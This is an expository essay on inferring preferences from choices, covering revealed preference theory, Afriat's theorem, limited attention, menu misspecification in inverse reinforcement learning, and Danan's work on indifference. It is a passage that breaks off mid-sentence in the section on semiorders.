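# What choices reveal about utility when an agent is indifferent or passive

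## What it means to infer preferences from choices

Revealed preference is a method for inferring what an agent wants from what it chooses. The agent may be a shopper, a household, an animal or a computer program. The method needs only a record of what the agent could have had and what it took. Economists have used the idea since 1938, mostly to study consumers, and a branch of machine learning called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies it to longer stretches of behaviour, such as driving a car. The method works best when someone takes one thing and visibly leaves another, and less well when someone does nothing.

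Suppose a person sits still in a cold room. They may be content with the cold. They may be indifferent, meaning they rank a cold room and a warm one as equally good. They may be unable to decide, meaning they don't rank the two at all, not even as equals. They may not know there is a heater behind the curtain, or they may want to be warm but think the electricity is too expensive. The room may also have no heater.

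A watcher who sees only the sitting cannot tell these six explanations apart. Searching the room would settle whether there is a heater. A watcher who can also change things can test two more explanations. Someone who wanted warmth but didn't know about the heater will probably get up on hearing of it, and someone put off by the bill will get up once the electricity is free. That leaves contentment, indifference and indecision. More watching won't separate these, because the person stays in the chair in all three cases. The watcher would have to create new choices, for instance by offering a small payment for switching the heater on, and it isn't obvious in advance how much even those would settle.

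Most people would call the sitter passive in every version of the story, but the word covers two quite different situations. Where there is a heater, the person could act and does not, and so ends up with the default. This is passive choice. Where there is no heater, the cold is an unchosen circumstance: it affects how well off the person is, and none of their available actions changes it. The difference matters because a passive choice at least leaves an alternative untaken, so the stillness might be some evidence of a preference, however weak. A person with no heater has turned nothing down, and their sitting there is no evidence at all about whether they like the cold. (The sitter who doesn't know about the heater is an awkward case. They could act, on the watcher's description of the room, but not on their own.)

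### Why economists turned to choice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and "utility" meant the amount of pleasure an option yields. Preferring one thing to another just meant getting more utility from it. Around the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure these amounts, and argued that economists should therefore study only the order in which people rank things. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for removing measurable utility from the theory altogether. This left the analysis of indifference, which studies the rates at which a consumer would swap one good for another and be no better or worse off.

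In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, applied the reformers' criticism to their own theory. He pointed out that if we cannot know by introspection how utility behaves, many people will doubt that we can know these rates of exchange that way either. Economists assumed that the rates follow a certain pattern as a consumer gets more of one good. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this except that it leads to demand curves that look plausible, which is a circular argument. He proposed to start again from choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

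Inferring preferences from choices is attractive because economists can agree on what a shopper bought and what else she could have afforded, even when they disagree about what she felt. The economist Andreu Mas-Colell, quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, took Samuelson's insight to be a general rule of method that data from feasible experiments must be able to refute a theory's basic axioms.

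Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews Samuelson's work from the Harvard years and finds that from about the middle of 1938 he favoured a theory of choice based on ordinal utility, that is, on rankings. Moscati calls the common picture of the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to abolish utility misleading. The 1938 paper led to more than one doctrine. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework that contains several theories that differ sharply.

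One of those differences bears directly on the cold room. Behaviourists hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend something close to this when they write that "standard economics does not address mental processes". If behaviourists are right, and if indifference and indecision would lead to the same choices from every possible set of options, then there is no fact about which of them keeps the sitter in the chair. Mentalists such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so there can be a fact that no choice reveals. I think their best argument, at least in the case of the heater, concerns belief.

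A person choosing a course of study acts on what they want and on what they think the course will lead to, and an observer who sees only the enrolment form has to guess at both. The same problem arises with the sitter who doesn't know about the heater. The sitter stays still because of a false belief about the room, and an observer who overlooks this will conclude that the sitter likes the cold.

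### Menus, rankings and the weak axiom

A friend offers a visitor tea or coffee, and the visitor can also go home. These three options are her menu, the set of things she can choose from.

An agent weakly prefers tea to coffee if she considers tea at least as good (tea $\succcurlyeq$ coffee). Two other relations follow from this one. If she considers tea at least as good as coffee but not the reverse, she strictly prefers tea (tea $\succ$ coffee). If she considers each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent (tea $\sim$ coffee).

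An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she considers at least one of them at least as good as the other. She can be indifferent between two options, but she cannot be undecided about how they compare. This is a stronger requirement than it looks, and people often make choices without meeting it. For example, a visitor who can have tea, have coffee or go home, and who knows she likes tea best, can choose tea without deciding whether she would rather have coffee or go home.

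Her preferences are transitive if they carry over along a chain, so that if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as going home, then tea is at least as good as going home. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Take a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back. She is thirty cents poorer with the stamp she started with, and the dealer can begin again. (The argument needs her to go on paying whatever has happened before, which a real collector might well refuse to do.)

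A standard counterexample to the assumption that indifference is transitive uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the first to the last.

An observer cannot see any of these relations, only what the visitor takes. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives a rule for inferring preferences from choices: if a consumer chose *x* when *y* was also available, for instance because *y* cost less, she has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she not reveal a preference for *y* over *x* on another occasion. In Samuelson's words, someone who selects batch one over batch two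 "does not at the same time select two over one".

The visitor can break this axiom without being erratic. On her first visit, she can have tea or go home, and she stays for tea. On her next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and she leaves. The first choice reveals a preference for tea over going home, and the second reveals the reverse, since tea was still on offer. The obvious explanation is that she learned something about the friend from the new offer. An observer could restore consistency by treating tea on the second visit as a different option from tea on the first, but that requires a judgement about what the options are, which her choices alone don't provide.

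Amartya Sen observed that an indifferent person can violate Samuelson's original version of the axiom without contradicting herself. A visitor who likes tea and coffee equally, for example, may take tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. Textbooks avoid this problem by letting the "chosen" set include everything she might take from a menu. But the Institute for New Economic Thinking article points out that, under this definition, an observer who has seen her take tea a thousand times still can't be certain that she would never take coffee.

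The weak axiom compares options two at a time. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 extends the comparison to chains of choices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases.

### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a higher number means a preferred option and equal numbers mean indifference. If the visitor ranks tea above coffee and coffee above going home, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do. So will 100, 2 and 1. Utility of this sort is ordinal: only the order of the numbers means anything, and any transformation that keeps the order is as good as the original. A ranking must be complete and transitive to have such a function. (For a finite set of options that is also enough; for infinite sets economists usually add a continuity condition.)

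An ordinal utility function therefore contains no information that the ranking lacks. Economists use it because they can apply the mathematics of maximisation to a function, for example to find the affordable basket of goods with the highest value.

Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the sizes of the gaps. The usual way to get it, which Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined, is to look at choices between gambles. Set the utility of tea at 1 and of going home at 0. Now offer the visitor either coffee for certain or a gamble that gives her tea with probability *p* and sends her home otherwise. Suppose she takes the coffee when *p* is 0.69 and the gamble when *p* is 0.71. Somewhere near 0.70 she must be roughly indifferent, and if she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, then

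$$u(\text{coffee}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. But the gap in utility between coffee and going home is now a bit more than twice the gap between tea and coffee on any scale the economist picks. The observer never saw the indifference on which this calculation rests. She saw a choice on either side of it, each of which looked like a strict preference, and inferred that the agent would be indifferent somewhere in between.

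According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the modern theory starts with preferences, and the theorist builds a utility function to represent them, so the utility numbers do not measure pleasure.

Economists call a quantity identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Choices from ordinary menus can identify at most the visitor's ranking, not the numbers 3, 2 and 1. Gambles, plus the assumption about averages, identify her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. A particular quantity may be identified even when the whole function is not. For sequential choices, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires the quantity to be the same under every reward function that fits the observed choice probabilities. For gambles, the ratio of the visitor's two utility gaps meets the analogous condition,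 but the number 0.7 alone does not.

### Choices that unfold over time

So far each choice has stood alone. Getting up to switch on a heater is different, because it takes effort now and brings warmth later. Computer scientists have a small set of terms for such problems.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as "room cold, heater off". An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as sitting still or pressing the switch. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action: a reliable heater makes "room warm" very likely after the switch, and a broken one leaves the room cold whatever the person does. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, in a given state for a given action. (Some authors attach it to the state alone; Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse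 Reinforcement Learning*, take it to describe how desirable a state is to be in.) The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a stream of rewards is worth

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy, finally, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

Suppose a cold step has utility 0, a warm step has utility 1, and getting up has utility −2 but makes the heater work without fail from the next step onwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the future warmth is worth 9 today, so getting up is worth 7 and sitting still is worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same warmth is worth only 1, so getting up is worth −1 and the person does better to stay put. Two people with these discount factors would choose differently even if they liked warmth and disliked effort equally, and an observer who ignored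 the discount factor would wrongly conclude that their tastes differ.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer typically has a set of trajectories, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took in each. In the version that Ramachandran and Amir set out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer also knows the transition probabilities. Some observers want the rewards to learn what a person prefers, and others want to train a machine to do what a skilled demonstrator does. Economists have a parallel method called dynamic discrete choice. In common formulations,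 both methods use the same model, in which the agent takes an action more often the greater the action's long-run value. Many different reward functions can yield the same behaviour, a difficulty for both methods that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its statement of the problem.

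## Options taken, options rejected and options never offered

A choice compares the option an agent takes with every option it rejects, so the rejected options also get a place in the agent's utility ranking. But if an agent takes two options on different occasions and never has to choose between them, an observer may have no idea which it prefers.

### What a single choice rules out

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can rank three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, in 13 ways. Six have no ties, three have a tie for first place, three have a tie for last place, and one has all three options tied.

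Suppose the agent takes *a* from the menu {*a*, *b*, *c*}. If it always takes something at least as good as everything else on the menu, then neither *b* nor *c* can be better than *a*. Six rankings pass this test:

$$a \succ b \succ c, \quad a \succ c \succ b, \quad a \succ b \sim c, \quad a \sim b \succ c, \quad a \sim c \succ b, \quad a \sim b \sim c.$$

Of the six rankings still possible, two put *b* above *c*, two put *c* above *b*, and two rank them equally. The observer now knows that *a* is at least as good as *b* and *c*, but still knows nothing about how *b* and *c* compare.

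An observer can learn more by removing *a* and letting the agent choose again. If the agent takes *b* from {*b*, *c*}, the two rankings with *c* above *b* drop out and four remain. A second observer, who assumes from the start that the agent has no ties, is left with two rankings after the first choice and only $a \succ b \succ c$ after the second. Both observers see the same behaviour, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption about ties, which neither choice tests.

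If a fourth option, *d*, was on neither menu, even the observer with a single ranking left can't tell whether *d* belongs above *a*, between *a* and *b*, between *b* and *c*, or below *c*. More choices from menus without *d* won't help. The observer needs *d* on a menu, or an assumption that connects *d* to the options the agent has already faced. Economists who study shopping usually assume that more of a good is always better, so if *d* is *a* with an extra apple, it goes above *a*.

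### Afriat's theorem

A shopper's menu is every bundle of goods she can afford. On occasion $k$ she faces prices $p_k$ and buys the bundle $x_k$, at a cost of $p_k \cdot x_k$. She rejected every other bundle that would have cost no more. If a rejected bundle would have cost strictly less, she could have bought it plus a little extra, so she must strictly prefer what she bought, given that more is better.

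These comparisons can form chains. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids a certain kind of circle: if a chain of comparisons leads from bundle $x$ down to bundle $y$, then $x$ must not have been strictly cheaper than $y$ on the occasion when she bought $y$. Afriat's theorem concerns a finite list of purchases. As Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out, the list satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function on which more is better accounts for every purchase. Both conditions also hold exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$, one of each per purchase, such that

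$$\phi_s \le \phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x_s - x_k) \quad \text{for every pair } k, s.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of bundle $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper on that occasion. The inequality limits how much better bundle $s$ can be than bundle $k$: by no more than the value of the extra money that $s$ would have cost at the time. Any numbers that satisfy the inequalities also give a complete utility function,

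$$U(x) = \min_k \{\phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x - x_k)\}.$$

For $N$ purchases this is a linear programme with $2N$ unknowns and about $N^2$ constraints, which a computer can solve quickly. The resulting utility function is continuous and concave (roughly, the shopper likes mixtures at least as much as extremes). A shopper whose tastes have neither property could make the same purchases, so no finite record of purchases can show that her tastes lack them.

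The theorem is a test of consistency, and a shopper can pass it without revealing much. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys four apples and one pear. The next week apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys one apple and four pears. Each bundle costs 6 when she buys it and would have cost 9 in the other week. If she had only 6 to spend each time, neither bundle was on the menu when she took the other. Afriat's inequalities reduce to

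$$\phi_2 - \phi_1 \le 3\lambda_1, \qquad \phi_1 - \phi_2 \le 3\lambda_2.$$

With both $\lambda$s at 1, the gap in utility can be anything from −3 to 3. Setting $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0$ gives, for $x$ apples and $y$ pears,

$$U(x, y) = \min\{x + 2y - 5,\; 2x + y - 6\}.$$

This function gives the first bundle a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, and nothing she could afford in either week has a higher utility than what she bought that week. Swapping the two constants gives $\min\{x + 2y - 6,\; 2x + y - 5\}$, which fits her purchases just as well but ranks the two bundles in the opposite order. An observer who has seen her buy both bundles therefore can't tell which she prefers.

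An economist could try a third week in which both fruits cost 1 and she has 5 to spend, so that she can afford either bundle. If she buys the four apples and one pear again, she likes that bundle at least as much as the other. But she may well buy something in between, such as two apples and three pears, and then the economist learns only that she likes it at least as much as the other two.

Purchases can also fail the test. If she had bought each bundle in the other week, when it cost 9 and the alternative cost only 6, the right-hand sides would have been $-3\lambda_1$ and $-3\lambda_2$. Adding the two inequalities would then give $0 \le -3(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible with positive $\lambda$s. Economists measure such failures with Afriat's efficiency index, the largest fraction $e$ for which the record becomes consistent when a bundle counts as rejected only if it cost no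 more than $e$ times what the shopper spent. The shopper in this example scores two thirds, where 1 is fully consistent.

Both the test and the index depend on the assumption that more is better. Krishnamurthy points out that this assumption excludes a constant utility function, which would make any purchase optimal. A shopper who didn't care what she ate could buy anything in any week, so no record of her purchases could count against the hypothesis that she is indifferent to everything.

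### From many utility functions to one

*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which uses Afriat's theorem as a model for other tests of rationality, notes that many utility functions may fit the same finite dataset. Recent work combining revealed preference with inverse reinforcement learning deals with this in two ways.

Krishnamurthy keeps the whole set of utility functions that fit the agent's choices. His main example is a radar that adjusts its settings as a drone manoeuvres around it. The drone's movements serve as prices and the radar's settings as purchases, and Afriat's inequalities test whether the radar is maximising a utility function. If it is, the analyst can use the set to predict the radar's next response. Krishnamurthy thinks a single best estimate would be useless here because the utility is only ordinal. His analyst also probes the agent, whereas the observer in classical IRL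 only watches what the agent does. Probing matters for the shopper too, since only a new set of prices could have let her choose between her two bundles.

The other way is to assume more about the shape of the function. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) presents an algorithm called PEARL, which first checks the purchases against GARP and scales them down by the efficiency index if they fail. The analyst then picks a utility formula with unknown parameters. Using its current estimates of the parameters, PEARL finds the cheapest bundle that would be as good as the one the consumer bought. If that bundle costs less than she spent, the estimates must be wrong, because they imply she could have done as well for less money. PEARL adjusts the estimates to shrink the difference and repeats. Grześkiewicz reports that PEARL recovers the true parameters from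 simulated purchases without noise when the analyst knows the right formula.

Knowing the formula is a strong condition, as the apples and pears example shows. Suppose an analyst assumes that the shopper's utility has the form $x^{\rho} + \theta y^{\rho}$, a common choice in economics. Her two purchases then imply that $\theta = 1$ and $\rho = ½$, so her utility function is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, which gives both bundles a utility of 3. The analyst would conclude that she is indifferent between them, even though she never had to choose.

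Grześkiewicz also replaces the formula with a neural network that is only required to be increasing and concave, and reports near-zero error in predicting simulated demand. Accurate predictions help someone setting a tax, but they don't guarantee the right ranking of bundles, at least when prices vary little. The two utility functions that ranked the shopper's bundles in opposite ways both accounted for everything she bought.

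### Options the agent didn't notice

An agent can only reject options she notices, and an observer may not know which those were. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who picks the best item on the first page of search results without looking further, though she may have preferred one on page two. Unless observers assume some limits on what she overlooks, they can't infer anything about her preferences from her choices, because she may have noticed only the item she took.

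Masatlioglu and colleagues propose a fairly mild limit on attention. If an agent overlooks an option, removing it doesn't change which others she notices. This holds both for someone who doesn't know the overlooked options exist and for someone who reads only the first page of results because reading further isn't worth her time.

Choices can reveal some preferences even when an agent overlooks options, provided that removing an overlooked option doesn't change which options she notices. Suppose she chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, but chooses *z* once *y* is removed. She must have noticed *y*, because removing it would otherwise have made no difference. Since she noticed *y* and still chose *x*, she prefers *x* to *y*. Her preference between *x* and *z* remains unknown. She may prefer *z* but have overlooked it when *y* was available, or prefer *x* but have overlooked it after *y* was removed.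 Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that such choices reveal only the preferences inferred in this way and those that follow from them by transitivity.

A consistent agent reveals nothing through this inference, though standard theory treats her as the ideal subject. If her choices satisfy the weak axiom, removing an option she didn't take never changes what she chooses, so there is no change to infer anything from. She might have a stable ranking of all the options, or she might notice only one at a time and have no use for a ranking.

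An observer who ignores attention can also get a person's preferences backwards. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a customer who only ever visits the first of a supermarket's two aisles. In terms of cereals, she likes muesli best, then bran, then corn, then oats. Each aisle holds two products, and the shop always puts corn and oats in the first aisle when it has them. Bran and oats come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and muesli goes in the first aisle only if there is space left after everything else is shelved. So she never buys bran while the shop has oats, and if those are the only two cereals in stock, she buys oats. An observer would naturally conclude that she prefers oats to bran.

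Changes in stock lead to a different conclusion. With all four cereals in the shop, she finds corn and oats in the first aisle and buys corn. When the oats sell out, bran takes their place and she buys bran, so she must have noticed the oats earlier and preferred corn. When the corn sells out too, muesli takes its place and she buys muesli, so by the same reasoning she must prefer bran to corn. It follows, correctly, that she prefers bran to oats.

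The reasoning depends on the limit holding. A shopper might overlook two boxes on a crowded shelf, then notice one of them after the other is removed. Her choice would then change even though she had never considered the removed box. The model also assumes that she is never indifferent between two options. If she were indifferent between *x* and *z*, she might switch for no reason, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she prefers *x* to *y*.

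### When a robot assumes the wrong menu

Designers of robots that learn from people face the same problem, usually without seeing the stock change. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop sells a cheap packet and a more expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

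A standard model of choice shows where the menu comes in. If the reward function has unknown parameters $\theta$, the probability that a person takes option $c$ from the menu $C$ is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}},$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward from $c$, and a higher $\beta$ means that the person more reliably takes the best option. The robot works backwards from the choice to $\theta$ with Bayes' rule. If the flashy packet is the only option, the fraction equals 1 whatever the shopper likes, and the robot should learn nothing. With the second packet in the sum, the purchase becomes more probable for people who like flashy packaging, and the robot shifts its estimate that way.

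Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four small grid worlds, where a robot had to learn how much a person minded lava and long routes. The simulated person demonstrated the best route on their real menu, and the robot interpreted that route as if it had been chosen from a different menu. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot then did, by the person's true reward function, than a robot with the right menu. Negative regret means the error helped.

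| Robot's assumed menu | Best option on the person's real menu? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

Most errors did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst nearly 25. In one such case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a menu that contained this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the other bad route. The person's choice was the worst on that menu, so the robot inferred that they liked lava and wanted to spend as long as possible crossing it.

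The averages in the first two rows are near zero because swapping the real and assumed menus turns one error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would demonstrate the same thing from either menu and the two errors are equally likely. Real errors are probably less balanced, because people overlook things in systematic ways. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. Assuming that one extra option produced a regret of 0.666.

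Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large menu, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. This seems sensible up to a point, but the peanut robot went wrong by assuming too large a menu. Its situation is the one in the fourth row, where the average regret was well above zero. The suggestion is also based on simulated people whose menus the experimenters mostly drew at random.

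### Which choices people find telling

People make the same kind of inference about each other, and they seem to pay close attention to which options were available. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed the options someone had faced and which one they took, and the option taken always included an item X. Forty-three students saw bags of different candies and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The other 42 saw sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

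The students who saw candies judged a choice the strongest evidence of a preference for X when someone took X alone and gave up a bag of four other candies. Cards with only one option ranked lowest. Cards on which every bag contained X ranked next lowest, and just above them was a card on which someone took X and three other candies over a single different one, as almost anyone would. An earlier report by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, gives the full ordering. In it, taking X over four separate candies was stronger evidence than taking it over one, and taking it over a single bag of three was stronger still.

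Jern and colleagues compared the students' order with a model that uses the formula above and adds up the utilities of the candies in each bag. In a small example from the 2017 paper, an observer thinks any candy has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and of 2 with probability 0.4, so X has an expected utility of 1.40. Seeing someone take X over A raises this to 1.51, and seeing them take X when A and B were both available raises it to 1.56. Seeing them take a bag of A and X over a bag of B raises it only to 1.45, because the person may have wanted A. If X is in both bags, it stays at 1.40.

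For candies, the model's order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order. A simpler rule, ordering the cards by how likely each choice would be if X were the person's favourite, gave a correlation of −0.51, largely because someone with only one option is certain to take it. Another, ordering them by how surprising each choice was, gave 0.74. It goes wrong when someone picks one of four bags that all contain X, because that choice is fairly surprising but gives no information about X. In the model, those cards and the single-option cards are equally uninformative, but the students put the single-option cards lower, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody had chosen anything.

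*The Child as Econometrician* applies similar reasoning to experiments in which children watch a character called Squirrel take the same kind of toy five times. If no other kind is available, Squirrel has to take that one regardless of what he likes, so the five choices support no conclusion about his preferences.

The students agreed less about shocks than about candies. Each student's order correlated with the group's at 0.76 on average, compared with 0.90 for candies. One reason is that "tolerates X" can be read in absolute or relative terms. Someone who accepts four shocks including X, when they could have had just one, probably doesn't mind X much in absolute terms, but their choice doesn't show whether X is easier to bear than the other three. When Jern and colleagues grouped the students by how they had ordered the cards, the absolute reading best fitted one group of eight, and the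 relative reading best fitted another group of twelve.

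## Choosing between equally good options

People do rank some options as equally good, although assuming they don't lets an observer learn more from each choice, as the example of *a*, *b* and *c* showed. Someone with two equally good options usually still has to take one of them, which Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, calls indifferent selection. An observer can't tell this apart from a choice based on strict preference.

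In Danan's example, a planner must choose between two policies that affect two people. Suppose the policies are to keep a bus stop at the south end of a street or move it to the north end. Ann strictly prefers the north end and says so. Ben doesn't mind either way, but when asked to choose, he says south. Moving the stop would make Ann better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. A planner who reads Ben's answer as a strict preference will think the move would hurt Ben, and may leave the stop where it is.

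Sellers can make the same mistake. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, imagines an island with one pizza maker, who wants to cut his menu to a single pizza. Half the islanders like vegetarian and four-cheese equally and ham less. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and vegetarian less. Everyone would be happy with four-cheese, but the pizza maker sees only the orders. If 40% of the orders are for vegetarian, 35% for ham and 25% for four-cheese, he keeps vegetarian and half his customers get the pizza they like least. If the islanders broke their ties by tossing coins, about half the orders would be for four-cheese and he would keep that one, at least with enough customers.

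Economists often assume that indifferent people randomise where an observer can see it. Danan finds this assumption hard to justify. Ben thinks either answer is harmless, so he has no reason to look for a coin, and he could just as well toss one in his head.

### Separating taste from behaviour

Danan gives each agent two rankings. The behavioural preference $a \succcurlyeq_B a'$ means that she would take $a$ if she had to choose between $a$ and $a'$. The cognitive preference $a \succcurlyeq_C a'$ means that she likes $a$ at least as much as $a'$. An observer can see only the behavioural ranking and wants to infer the cognitive one. It is hard even to describe the planner's mistake about Ben without this second ranking, although a strict behaviourist would say there is nothing to infer beyond the behavioural one.

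One assumption links the two:

$$a \succ_C a' \;\Rightarrow\; a \succ_B a'.$$

Danan assumes that if an agent strictly likes one option better, she takes it, but accepts that addicts may be an exception. If she likes two options equally, she may take either. Danan also assumes that both rankings are complete, so the cognitive ranking can differ from the behavioural one only by having more ties.

Suppose an agent chooses between bundles of two goods. She always takes the bundle with the larger total, and if the totals are equal, she takes the one with more of good 1. She takes (3, 1) over (2, 2), since both total 4 and the first has more of good 1.

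At least three cognitive rankings fit everything she does. She may have strict preferences throughout and actually like (3, 1) better than (2, 2). She may care only about the total and use good 1 as a convenient tie-breaker. Or she may be indifferent among all the bundles and follow the whole procedure out of habit. No further choices between bundles could rule out any of the three, because each is compatible with her complete behavioural ranking. To choose among them, the observer has to add assumptions about tastes.

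### Savage's small bonus

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a way to detect indifference, which Danan later made precise. If someone is indifferent between two options, adding any bonus to one, however small, should make her choose it. If she strictly prefers one, a small enough bonus on the other shouldn't change her choice.

The agent takes (3, 1) over (2, 2), though both bundles total 4. If 0.01 of good 2 is added to (2, 2), its total rises to 4.01 and she takes it instead. A bonus of 0.0001 would have the same effect. She also takes (3, 1) over (2, 1), but adding 0.01 to (2, 1) brings its total to only 3.01, so she still takes (3, 1). The bonus would have to be more than 1 to change her choice.

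Savage's test therefore suggests that she is indifferent between (3, 1) and (2, 2), and strictly prefers (3, 1) to (2, 1). Both results fit the hypothesis that she cares only about the total.

### Danan's theorem

Danan proves that the cognitive ranking is unique under three conditions. The agent always takes an option she strictly likes better. Her tastes are continuous: if she likes a series of options at least as much as $a'$, and they get closer and closer to $a$, then she also likes $a$ at least as much as $a'$. And her tastes are nonsatiated: however small a change to an option she allows, some change within that limit would be a strict improvement. (The formal version of this last condition is slightly stronger, because Danan doesn't assume transitivity.) Then, for any two options,

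$$a \succcurlyeq_C a' \iff a \in \mathrm{cl}\{x : x \succcurlyeq_B a'\}.$$

The set in brackets contains every option she would take over $a'$. Its closure, written cl, also includes any option that members of the set come arbitrarily close to. In words, she likes $a$ at least as much as $a'$ exactly when she would take $a$, or options arbitrarily close to $a$, over $a'$.

To prove this, first suppose that she likes $a$ at least as much as $a'$. By nonsatiation, there are options arbitrarily close to $a$ that she likes strictly more than $a'$. She would take those over $a'$, so $a$ is in the closure. Conversely, suppose that $a$ is in the closure, so that she would take options arbitrarily close to $a$ over $a'$. She must like each of them at least as much as $a'$, because otherwise she would have taken $a'$. By continuity, she likes $a$ at least as much as $a'$.

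In the example, she would take (2, 2.01), (2, 2.001) and so on over (3, 1), and these bundles converge to (2, 2). So she likes (2, 2) at least as much as (3, 1). She also takes (3, 1) over (2, 2), so she likes (3, 1) at least as much, which means she is indifferent between the two.

Continuity excludes preferences that are strict between every pair of options, since it doesn't allow a strict preference for (3, 1) over (2, 2) that every bonus, however small, would overturn. Nonsatiation excludes indifference to everything, much as the assumption that more is better excluded a constant utility function in Afriat's theorem. The condition that she takes whatever she strictly prefers excludes people who act against their own tastes. Without it, any tastes would be compatible with any behaviour.

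The theorem gives no evidence that these conditions are true. Someone who cared about good 1, but only when the totals were equal, would behave exactly like the agent in the example, and Savage's test would wrongly classify her as indifferent. Such tastes seem odd for apples and pears, but less odd for someone who, say, uses price as a tie-breaker between medical treatments.

The conditions also make a utility function possible. Because of the way the agent breaks ties, no utility function can represent her behaviour in the ordinary sense, but $u(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ represents her cognitive ranking. It correctly predicts her choice whenever the totals differ, but does not predict what she does when they are equal.

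### Where the test fails

The test needs a bonus that can be made as small as the observer likes, but Danan points out that money doesn't come in infinitely small amounts. If a bonus of one cent changes someone's choice, she may have been indifferent, or she may have had a strict preference worth less than a cent. Danan thinks small bonuses are still worth using. An experimenter who finds a surprising pattern of strict preferences could at least check whether it persists when a small bonus is added. The bonus could also be slightly better quality or slightly earlier delivery instead of money, though for some choices it is hard to think of a suitable bonus.

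The bonus also has to be something the agent wants more of. Suppose Ben is indifferent about the bus stop, but is so rich or so uninterested in money that he doesn't care about a few cents. He says south, the planner offers him a cent to say north, and he says south again. The planner would wrongly conclude that he strictly prefers the south end. An oversized bonus can cause the opposite error by hiding a real preference.

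The most common difficulty is probably that people can't detect very small differences. This was the point of the thousand cups of coffee, where nobody could taste one extra grain of sugar. In a standard model of such cases, called a semiorder, an agent strictly prefers $a$ to $b$ only if

$$u(a) > u(b) + 1,$$

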